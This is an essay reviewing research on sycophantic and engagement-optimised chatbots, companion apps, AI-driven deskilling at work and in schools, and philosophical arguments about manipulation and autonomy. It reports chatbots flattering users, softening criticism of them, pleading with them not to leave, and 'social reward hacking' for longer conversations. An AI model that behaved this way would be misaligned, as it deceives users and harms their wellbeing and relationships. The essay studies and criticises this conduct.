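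In a longer experiment, 1,364 people were divided among a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. The flattered group then rated its satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

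People in the flattered group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, though they didn't feel significantly less understood by other people. The narrower gap statistically explained about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues also considered whether flattery had turned people against those they had quarrelled with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation didn't increase blame towards the other person, though flattery can reduce willingness to apologise.

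This is the best evidence for the comparison effect, but satisfaction differed by only a fifth of a point, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. The difference was also between two kinds of chatbot, so it suggests that flattery is the problem and doesn't show that a neutral chatbot makes human company less satisfying. Three weeks may be too short to tell whether dissatisfied people eventually see their friends less. When another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to.

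### Teenagers

Chatbots could plausibly have larger effects on teenagers than on adults, who usually have years of friendship to compare a chatbot with. Teenagers are still learning how to disagree with a friend and make up afterwards, and a companion that always gives way offers little practice. However, the trials described above recruited adults and university students.

Survey estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary widely. *Living with AI Companions* notes that a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, found that roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Pew and Gallup found rates of only 12% to 33% for comparable uses, but the surveys measured different things. Common Sense Media counted anyone who had tried a digital friend or character, and many had done so for entertainment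 or out of curiosity.

In the Common Sense Media survey, 80% of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with friends than with AI, and only 6% spent more time with AI. But about a third had discussed something important with a companion instead of a person, and about a third found these conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends.

Whether confiding in a chatbot displaces human contact depends on what the person would have done without it. A boy who tells a chatbot that he is being bullied might otherwise have told his mother, or nobody. Many young people find it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist, according to research cited by Ibrahim and colleagues. Talking to the chatbot could help the boy tell an adult later. But if it satisfies him enough that he keeps quiet, he may lose the only help that could stop the bullying.

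Parents and ethics committees would be reluctant to let researchers assign children to months of heavy companion use, but Character.AI's removal of users under 18 offers a natural experiment. If the teenagers who lost their companions then spent more time with friends than similar teenagers on other apps did, that would be good evidence that the companions had been taking time they would have spent with other people. If they moved to another chatbot or spent more time alone, that would look less likely.

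## What happens to skills when AI is designed to replace workers

People can also lose practice at work, where the employer usually decides how much of a task AI takes over. One customer-service firm might give its staff a program that suggests answers, while another installs a bot that takes the calls. Both may cut the cost of a call, but after a year the first firm's staff will have handled thousands of ordinary problems, while the second firm's staff will have handled only those the bot couldn't solve.

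### Taking over a task or extending the person who does it

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, compare two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who need special training and federal certification in the United States. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained worker through a repair. The other analyses a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, recommends tests, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. Both tools get the aircraft repaired, but the first makes the mechanic's expertise unnecessary, while the second lets the mechanic take on harder faults.

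The three economists call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Only technologies that create new kinds of skilled work, as fibre-optic cabling did for electricians, unambiguously meet this definition. Tools that extend people's abilities can still hurt some workers. If the second tool lets a novice diagnose faults that used to require a veteran, the veteran faces more competition.

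*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that when machines imitate what people already do, workers become easier to replace and lose the bargaining power they need to claim a share of the gains. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less value. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of leisure and cheap pottery, but not modern medicine.

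Some critics find the distinction too loose. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls it conceptually vague and under-tested, and asks why people contest the automation of office work when they often accept it in factories. The economist Joshua Gans complains that he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is after reading a paper meant to define it. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that most real technologies mix several categories. They suspect that an assistant that guides cleaners through their work and Amazon's app for managing delivery drivers use much the same technology and differ only in purpose.

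These objections matter most for predictions about wages. The distinction is easier to apply to skills, because an observer can usually see whether the person or the machine does the part of the task that requires judgement.

### Why firms may choose replacement

Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why managers favour replacement. Labour is the biggest cost in almost every company, and putting a machine into an existing job is simpler than reorganising the work around new abilities. A familiar task with a measurable output is also easy to A/B test. But comparing the cost of a call from month to month, like Chai's use of conversation length, is convenient but incomplete. It can miss a loss of staff skills that may take years.

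A firm's owners can even gain from a tool that reduces output. Workers whose knowledge is hard to replace often earn more than they could elsewhere, a difference economists call a rent. If a tool makes those workers replaceable, the owners can keep the rent. The invented figures below show how this might work at a repair company.

| Per year | No new tool | Tool that extends mechanics | Tool that replaces their expertise |
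|---|---|---|---|
| Value of repairs | $10.0m | $11.0m | $9.8m |
| Mechanics' pay | $6.0m | $6.8m | $4.0m |
| Cost of the tool | – | $0.1m | $0.5m |
| Left for the owners | $4.0m | $4.1m | $5.3m |

The extending tool produces the most value, but the owners receive only $100,000 of the gain. They make $1.3 million more with the replacement, although the company does less work and pays more for the tool. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn rents. They add that the US tax code taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software to replace them, and that AI companies that sell automation have reason to keep building it.

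The economists admit that nobody has authoritative figures on how much AI investment goes into replacing workers, and that their impression is partly anecdotal. Replacement can also be better for everyone, for example when it makes a service much cheaper and the displaced skill takes only an afternoon to learn.

### How deskilling feeds on itself

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of automated plants and aircraft automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, including taking over when the system fails. But an operator who rarely does the work by hand gets worse at it, and emergencies are harder to handle than routine work. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her time relied on supervisors who had learned their skills as manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

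Her argument implies a loop in which a worker hands a task to a machine, stops practising it, becomes less skilled and so misses more of the machine's errors. The machine then seems more reliable than it is, and the worker struggles more without it, so they hand over more.

Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors in every 1,000 insurance claims, and an experienced assessor catches 18 of them, so 2 get through. Five years later, the system makes only 10 errors, but the assessor is out of practice and catches half, so 5 get through and customers are worse off even though the AI is twice as accurate.

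Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm where ordinary software had long handled the records of clients' fixed assets. Neither staff nor managers noticed the loss of skill until the firm stopped using the software and people struggled to do the work themselves. Not all skills fade at the same rate. When Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator, the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

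Even skilled people miss many of a machine's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Expertise gave some protection, which the loop would gradually remove.

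The most widely discussed medical evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the system was introduced. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

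A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but deskilling may not explain all of it. The study was observational, and the centres did far more examinations in the second period (1,382), so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced. Either the AI made up for about half of a real loss of skill, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may instead have stopped searching as hard, which might be easier to reverse.

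### Learners who get the answers

Novices have less skill to lose than endoscopists, but relying on AI may keep them from acquiring it in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practising mathematics in Turkey. Some had a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and the rest had only their books and notes. During practice, pupils with the standard chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same. The pupils who had used the standard chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

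Adults who already have related skills can be affected too. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from a research programme at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. They all then took a quiz without AI.

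The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. The paper describes this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which probably taught them how. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the AI.

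Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code were the slowest and scored the lowest, at 31 minutes and 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so we don't know whether the gap would last.

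Evidence from university courses is more confusing. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*) randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI tutor to their course websites. The University of Maryland had asked for the study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 of its students, according to Barshay (2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered students' final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and their recorded participation in online activities by 0.90. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not attended university as for other students.

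However, only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor (Bartanen, 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). If the whole effect came from using it, the average user would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to move an average student almost to the bottom of the class. An effect that large is hard to believe when many students opened the tool only once. Bartanen concludes that the data don't support the paper's main claims. Access might have affected non-users too, for instance if instructors changed how they taught, but chance differences between the 30 instructors are at least as plausible an explanation. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning, though its low uptake is good evidence that students may ignore a tutor they are given.

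### When people become better at the work

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond tested whether customer-support agents struggle when their AI stops working, as they should if AI help always weakens skills. They followed more than 5,000 agents at a software company. The AI suggested replies during live chats, based on patterns in the best agents' work, and the agents could edit or ignore them. The company introduced the AI gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting.

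Agents with AI resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained little and the quality of their work dropped slightly. When outages cut off the AI's suggestions, agents still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. This gain was larger for agents who had used the system longer and for those who had followed its advice more closely, which is the opposite of what the deskilling loop predicts.

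Other workers haven't kept their gains. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and others in which AI enabled consultants without technical training to do data-science tasks, but they could no longer do them after losing access. This may be because the AI could do most of the unfamiliar technical work for them, whereas the support agents saw similar problems every day, had to judge each suggestion, and soon found out whether it had satisfied the customer. No experiment has compared the two situations directly.

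Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the company's trial in Sierra Leone of a version of Gemini designed to guide pupils through problems. The trial involved 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes, half of which used Gemini in about two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers introduced each topic, had pupils work on it in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. On a test run by an outside organisation, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile.

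Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that pupils asked for solutions in 25% of their questions in the first week and 10% in the last.

Pupils who were already better at maths gained more. Each standard deviation of prior ability added 0.195 to the effect, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. In the call centre, by contrast, the weakest workers gained most. The trial also compared Gemini lessons with ordinary teaching, so the tablets, pair work and discussions may account for some of the improvement. The estimate of the average effect was imprecise too, with a range of 0.03 to 0.49.

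University students made a similar average gain in a larger trial, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-play with simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later, and compared the results with exam scores from earlier years. Students in the AI classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams taken without AI.

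Their recorded course activity and course ratings didn't change significantly, and both estimates were slightly negative. A developer who judged these tools by engagement or satisfaction would have seen no reason to keep them.

### What separates the gains from the losses

These tools differ partly in whether the learner still has to work out the answer. In the Turkish schools, the same underlying model hurt exam scores when it gave answers freely and did no measurable harm when it gave hints. The Maryland tutor answered directly by default. It could also guide students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of term. Hints alone may only prevent harm, however, since the Turkish pupils who received them did no better on the exam than pupils without AI.

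Most instructors in the 19-university trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. This rule is sensible but may not always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Rilke gave 334 students either a textbook alone or a textbook with an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than students who first had to read on their own.

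People's reasons for using the AI may explain part of this. Fischer's students knew they would earn money for doing well on a test, so they had a reason to learn from the tutor. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as quickly as possible and paid them a flat fee, which rewards delegating the work to the AI. A junior employee whose manager counts completed tasks is in much the same position as those programmers, even if the firm also hopes the employee is learning.

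Teachers probably contributed to the gains as well. Li and colleagues attribute their result to instructors who knew their students and kept improving the tools. This explanation is plausible but untested, because their trial had no group with a standard chatbot and could not show which designs worked. Students may not always need a teacher alongside the AI, though. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors with fairly simple instructions produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors on the GRE, a graduate school admission test.

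Bainbridge recommended that people who already have a skill practice it regularly, by hand or in a simulator. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, so alternating between working with and without AI may not be enough. It might help more if doctors recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's, and then learned which growths they had missed. This would keep them searching, and the clinic would notice if their skill declined.

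### Teachers, colleagues and first jobs

Workers who get help from AI have less reason to ask their colleagues. In the Maryland trial, students who used the tutor were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they now asked their instructors fewer questions and sent them fewer messages. In the 19-university trial, about a quarter of the 25 instructors interviewed noticed changes in how students used human support, and one said fewer students came to office hours.

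Nobody loses much when a student stops emailing a teacher about deadlines. But questions also help teachers notice when a student is lost, and students may find it easier to raise a serious problem with a teacher they have already spoken to. Some instructors partly made up for this by reading the AI chat logs to see where students were struggling.

AI can also affect people who don't use it. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of AI use by teachers. Their students found the classes less interesting, enjoyable and important, and were less motivated to learn.

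Evidence about how AI affects work with colleagues relies more on workers' own accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some said they now took most of their questions to Claude first, and one senior engineer said junior colleagues asked for help less often. Others said they worked with their teams as much as before. Staff at an AI company probably use AI more than almost anyone, so their experience may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere, or it may be particular to their workplace.

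Experts often teach people whose help they need, so when they no longer need that help, mentoring can decline even if everyone wants it to continue. Matthew Beane (2019) observed this in surgery. In a traditional operation, the surgeon needs a trainee's hands, and the trainee learns by helping. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control all the instruments, so many trainees mostly watched and got far less practice. The robot took over the tasks through which trainees had learned, even though it did not replace the surgeon. AI could have the same effect in a law office if it writes the first drafts that a senior lawyer used to give to a junior.

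Firms may also see less need for people to work together. In an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found that individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. The individuals with AI also reported more positive emotions than people who worked alone without it. A manager might reasonably conclude that one person is enough, but the experiment covered only a short project and could not show what two colleagues would learn from each other over a year.

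Some people may never get a first job in which to learn. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline. Employment fell mostly where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, and held up better where they used it to assist with them. This pattern fits the distinction between replacing and extending workers, and it persisted when the researchers compared workers within the same firms. However, they did not randomise which firms adopted AI, and technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

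## The moral case against such design, and the replies

A company can harm people without wronging them. Few would say that a good bakery wrongs the worse one next door by putting it out of business. A company can also wrong someone who benefits, for example by lying to a customer who ends up pleased with the purchase. Evidence that a chatbot makes some users lonelier or some workers less skilled therefore doesn't settle whether its maker acted wrongly. Critics argue that the makers of such products do act wrongly, mainly by manipulating people, undermining their autonomy, offering a counterfeit of friendship, and treating people as a source of revenue or a cost to remove.

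### Manipulation

Critics argue that manipulating people is wrong without a strong justification, that longer sessions and higher ratings don't provide one, and that some chatbots manipulate their users. Most of the dispute is about the last claim, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, argue that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decision in a way that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of, and that the manipulator intends to keep hidden. A manager who offers her staff overtime pay persuades them, and one who threatens to sack them coerces them, but in both cases the staff know what is happening and can take it into account. Manipulated people don't get that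 chance, which is why they feel like puppets when they find out.

Klenk (2021), a philosopher of technology, defends a rival account in *(Online) manipulation*, arguing that manipulation can be quite open. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also finds it odd that, on the hidden-influence account, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer notices. Susser and colleagues can answer that the salesman tried and failed, but Klenk worries that their view encourages governments to educate the public and leave the salesmen alone.

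Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. People act manipulatively if they want someone to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reason to do so. They may still plan the method carefully. A salesman who would say whatever worked is manipulative even if what he says is true. Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that parents often manipulate small children permissibly.

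The two accounts differ on a companion chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" when the user says goodbye. The plea itself isn't hidden. Susser and colleagues considered a similar case, in which Uber told drivers who were trying to log off that demand was high or that they had nearly reached an earnings target. They concluded that the drivers might feel pressure but that the messages weren't manipulative, because Uber neither hid them nor targeted them closely. Their verdict would change if Uber timed the messages for when a driver's bills came due. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's plea could become manipulative if the app used its memory to plead on the nights when the user was loneliest.

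If manipulation requires hiding something, whether a message is manipulative depends on what must be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the purpose of the influence, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced. A user can read the plea without knowing that the company keeps such pleas because they lengthen sessions. If hiding that fact is enough, the plea is manipulative, but so are many advertising slogans, since customers rarely know about the A/B tests used to choose them.

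By Klenk's definition, a chatbot's plea of "I need you" is clearly manipulation if the company wants longer sessions and doesn't care how it gets them. The chatbot doesn't need anyone, so the plea gives the user no real reason to stay. But the audit of companion apps couldn't establish why the chatbots pleaded. If the plea came from romantic fiction in the training data and nobody intended it, the definition is harder to apply, because it requires someone with an aim.

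Unintended flattery raises the same problem. It can be well hidden. Li and colleagues found that models judged users more gently than strangers for the same conduct, but they could compare the two verdicts, and a user normally sees only one. The changes also went almost entirely in the user's favour. The models often dropped criticisms when they addressed the person concerned, but Llama dropped only 4.0% of its favourable judgements and Claude dropped none. The researchers drew on ingratiation theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people win approval. It holds that flattery often depends on the flatterer concealing that they have adjusted an opinion to please. But there is no evidence that anyone at these companies set out to conceal such adjustments, so Susser and colleagues' definition doesn't cover them.

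Klenk's definition may cover them, depending on how indifferent the company was. Chai's original method is a clear case, because it scored replies only by whether the user was likely to keep writing. OpenAI's reward signals for GPT-4o included correctness as well as users' approval, so the company wasn't indifferent to whether the model's answers were sound, even if it gave approval too much weight. In his later paper, Klenk calls his test the "indifference criterion" and suggests that it can apply to a system's function, even if nobody intends the manipulation. Much unintended flattery would then count as manipulation, but this requires accepting manipulation without a manipulator, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

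The strongest objection to the argument is that people influence each other like this all the time and often enjoy it. Friends beg each other to stay for one more drink, and novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, much as a chatbot does when it says "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." But a reader buys a thriller for the suspense and the novelist has a story to tell, whereas the companion app's user has just said that they want to leave and the chatbot may have nothing to add.

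The charge of manipulation is convincing against a company that selects replies for their effect on usage and ignores whether they help the user, but much less so against one that tries to train an honest model and fails. The definition of manipulation also affects the remedy. If the wrong is hiding the influence, the company can fix it by disclosing the influence, but if the wrong is indifference to whether replies help the user, the company has to change what it rewards. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues favour the second remedy, since flattery influenced people about as much when they knew that an AI had written it.

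### Autonomy and attention

A person can get what they want at a given moment and still not be in control of their life. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this in 1971 by distinguishing desires from desires about desires. His "unwilling addict" craves a drug but also wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he does what he wants in one sense, yet he feels moved by a force other than his own will. For Frankfurt, people have freedom of the will when they can act on the desires they want to act on.

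Someone who types "I really must go to sleep" and is still chatting an hour later is a mild version of the unwilling addict. In economic terms, this is the conflict described by the two-preference model. The moral argument is that it is wrong to profit by strengthening people's desires against their considered wishes, and that a company does this if it trains a product to prolong use without asking whether people want that.

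James Williams, who worked at Google before he became a philosopher, asks readers of *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018) to imagine a satnav that keeps taking them to places they didn't choose. They would soon stop using it, yet people accept apps that companies design to increase numbers such as time on site, which nobody has as a personal goal. Williams describes three kinds of attention as lights. The "spotlight" lets people do the task in front of them, the "starlight" lets them follow their longer-term goals, and the "daylight" lets them reflect on which goals to have. An endless feed mainly interferes with the spotlight and the starlight. Flattery is more of a threat to the daylight, because people who are told that all their plans are sound have less reason to reconsider them.

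Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's test in 1975, arguing that desires about desires are only further desires and asking why they should count as more truly the person's own. Chatbots also make this a practical problem, because the product may have shaped the desires that the test relies on. Suppose a man's companion app spends a year telling him that his friends don't appreciate him. He now spends most evenings with the app and, when he thinks about it, is glad that he does. He passes Frankfurt's test, but perhaps only because of what the app told him.

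Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want or what they ought to do. Researchers have usually assumed that people's wants are settled before they meet the system. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) makes the central argument that, in a long relationship, the system can change both what the user wants and how the user rates it, so the wants and ratings that developers rely on can change as the system is used. The paper uses "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning AI with people's goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other.

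"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" calls one kind of failure "social reward hacking". In a standard example of ordinary reward hacking, a robot rewarded for cleaning learns to knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations, more personal disclosures or higher ratings at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. A companion that makes a user doubt their friends and then comforts them for being lonely would, like the robot, be creating the problem it then relieves.

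If users' stated preferences can't be the final standard, one alternative is the three basic needs that Kirk and colleagues take from psychological research: competence, autonomy and close relationships. They also want systems that help users notice patterns in the relationship that they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". This improves on Frankfurt's test because the verdict depends on whether the man with the companion app would still be glad of his evenings if he knew how he had come to prefer them. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because good teachers also change what their pupils want, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes in preference are hard to distinguish from undue influence.

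### The paternalism objection

Defenders of these products reply that adults may choose comfort. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. A nurse who comes home exhausted and wants an hour of uncritical kindness may understand her own needs well. A critic who says this isn't what she "really" wants may be mistaking his own preferences for hers. Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that once people divide the self into higher and lower parts, they can bully others in the name of their higher selves and call it freedom.

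This is a strong objection to banning companion apps for adults or making chatbots lecture them, but a much weaker defence of features that work against a user's stated wishes. If a company removes the plea at goodbye, the nurse can still talk for as long as she likes. The company has to choose some response to "goodbye", and a neutral farewell interferes with her decision less than a plea does. Many people also ask for help against their own impulses, as the demand for time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed, and it isn't paternalistic to give them that help.

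Mill allowed some interference even with adults. If a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, a passer-by with no time to warn him may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers now call this soft paternalism, which protects people from choices they make in ignorance or without real control. People who mistake flattery for an honest opinion are in a similar position to the man at the bridge. There is usually time to warn them, though, and giving them an honest answer does that without restricting them.

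The objection succeeds where people know what they are getting. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pep talk before a job interview isn't deceived by the praise, and nothing is wrong with providing it. A widow who has thought about her companion app, knows how it works and would choose it again has a good claim to keep it, even if she uses it for four hours a day. The objection doesn't cover children, whom Mill explicitly excluded from his principle. The argument from autonomy is therefore a reason to reject design that defeats what informed users want for themselves, but not a reason to object to heavy use in general.

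### False friendship

Aristotle thought that friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and that each knows the other does. He said that a fondness for wine isn't friendship, because wine can't return the feeling and it would be ridiculous to wish it well. A chatbot can produce the words of a friend, but if it has no goodwill toward the user, it isn't a friend by Aristotle's standard either.

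Critics argue that friendship is one of the best things in a human life and depends on real mutual goodwill, while chatbots show signs of goodwill without having any. They say that people who accept the substitute lose something valuable even if they feel fine. Sherry Turkle described the attraction of digital company as "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) extends this description to advice, using the term "advisory intimacy without a subject". The user feels that a counsellor has understood them, although nobody has understood anything or will answer for the advice.

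Catholic teaching reaches a similar conclusion. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence from two of its departments, accepts that AI can simulate empathetic responses but denies that it can feel empathy. In its view, emotions involve a person's whole relation to the world, including the body, and empathy means recognising another person as unique and grasping even the meaning of their silences. A secular reader can doubt that a body is essential and still agree that today's chatbots lack what empathy requires. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) draws on research into human communication to compare flattery with empathy, and describes sycophancy as a superficial imitation of empathy. A reply aimed at pleasing the listener is flattery even if it is accurate.

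In *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, written more than four centuries after Aristotle, Plutarch warned that a skilled flatterer imitates everything about a friend, including frankness. He advised people to look for consistency. He said he did not need a friend who changed when he changed and nodded when he nodded, because his shadow did that better. Modern researchers use much the same test when they challenge a chatbot's correct answer to see if it gives way. Plutarch thought people are easily taken in because self-love makes everyone their own greatest flatterer, so they welcome others who confirm what they already think.

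Kirk and colleagues quote the chief executive of Replika asking how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises. Plutarch would have considered such a companion a flatterer.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) and earlier work that people develop patience, honesty and care through practice, as they would a craft. Technology that takes away this practice, she argues, can cause "moral deskilling". Chatbots don't require people to practise these virtues, whereas friends do when they turn up late, sulk or need a lift to the hospital.

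A little evidence supports the first step of this argument. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with human company than people who used a neutral one. Both chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style, so the difference probably came from the constant affirmation rather than from warmth. But dissatisfaction isn't the same as a loss of skill, and it would take years to find out whether users become worse at listening or making up after a quarrel. People can also use a chatbot for practice, for instance by rehearsing a difficult conversation before having it with their sister.

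The best reply to the argument from friendship is that comfort has value wherever it comes from. If talking to an AI makes an elderly man who can't leave his flat feel less alone for an hour, that hour is better for him, and it would be unkind to tell him his relief wasn't real. He can be comforted without being deceived, just as people cry over characters in novels without believing in them. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2019 that robots could at least offer the lesser kinds of friendship Aristotle described, which people value because they are useful or pleasant.

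People often seem to keep the difference in mind. Bertina and Shakeri describe a study in which participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists. The participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more empathetic and more helpful, but still said they would rather take their own problems to a human.

Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the "experience machine", suggests that people want more than comfort. He imagined a machine that could give someone any experience they liked, including that of having friends, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want actual friends, not only the feeling of having them. But they are imagining giving up a whole life for the machine. A man alone in his flat gives up very little when he opens an app, so the example has less force for him than for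 a student surrounded by potential friends.

The argument therefore holds against presenting a chatbot as a real friend, and against designs that encourage people to settle for it when they could have human company. It is not a reason to deny comfort to people who have little else. Even the Vatican says that AI can contribute to human fulfilment if it helps people form genuine connections with one another. But a well-meaning company can detect the comfort much more easily than the loss. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that the benefits of companionship show up at once in measures of satisfaction and engagement, whereas current alignment methods can barely detect its effect on someone's relationships over the years.

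### People treated as means

Immanuel Kant held that one must never treat people merely as a means, but always also as ends in themselves. The word "merely" matters because everyone uses bakers and bus drivers as means without wronging them. Onora O'Neill suggested in 1985 that the test is whether people could in principle consent to the way someone treats them. They can't if the treatment depends on deceiving or coercing them.

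An ordinary subscriber who pays $20 a month for a useful assistant passes this test easily. Someone who stays in a chat because of a curiosity hook is a harder case. The hook has less effect on people who perceive manipulative intent, so it works partly because users don't see its purpose. Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argued in 2021 that addictive social media is also demeaning, because users help make the product more addictive for themselves. Chai's users were in a similar position, since each conversation supplied more labels for the model that chose replies to keep them talking.

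The obvious objection is that there is nothing wrong with being a source of revenue. Adam Smith observed that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence, and the dinner is no worse for it. This is correct but incomplete. A company can care about both its users' money and their welfare, and outsiders can't tell which matters more to it while the two go together. They learn more when the two conflict. OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o despite testers' doubts, which counts against the company, but withdrew it within days, which counts in its favour.

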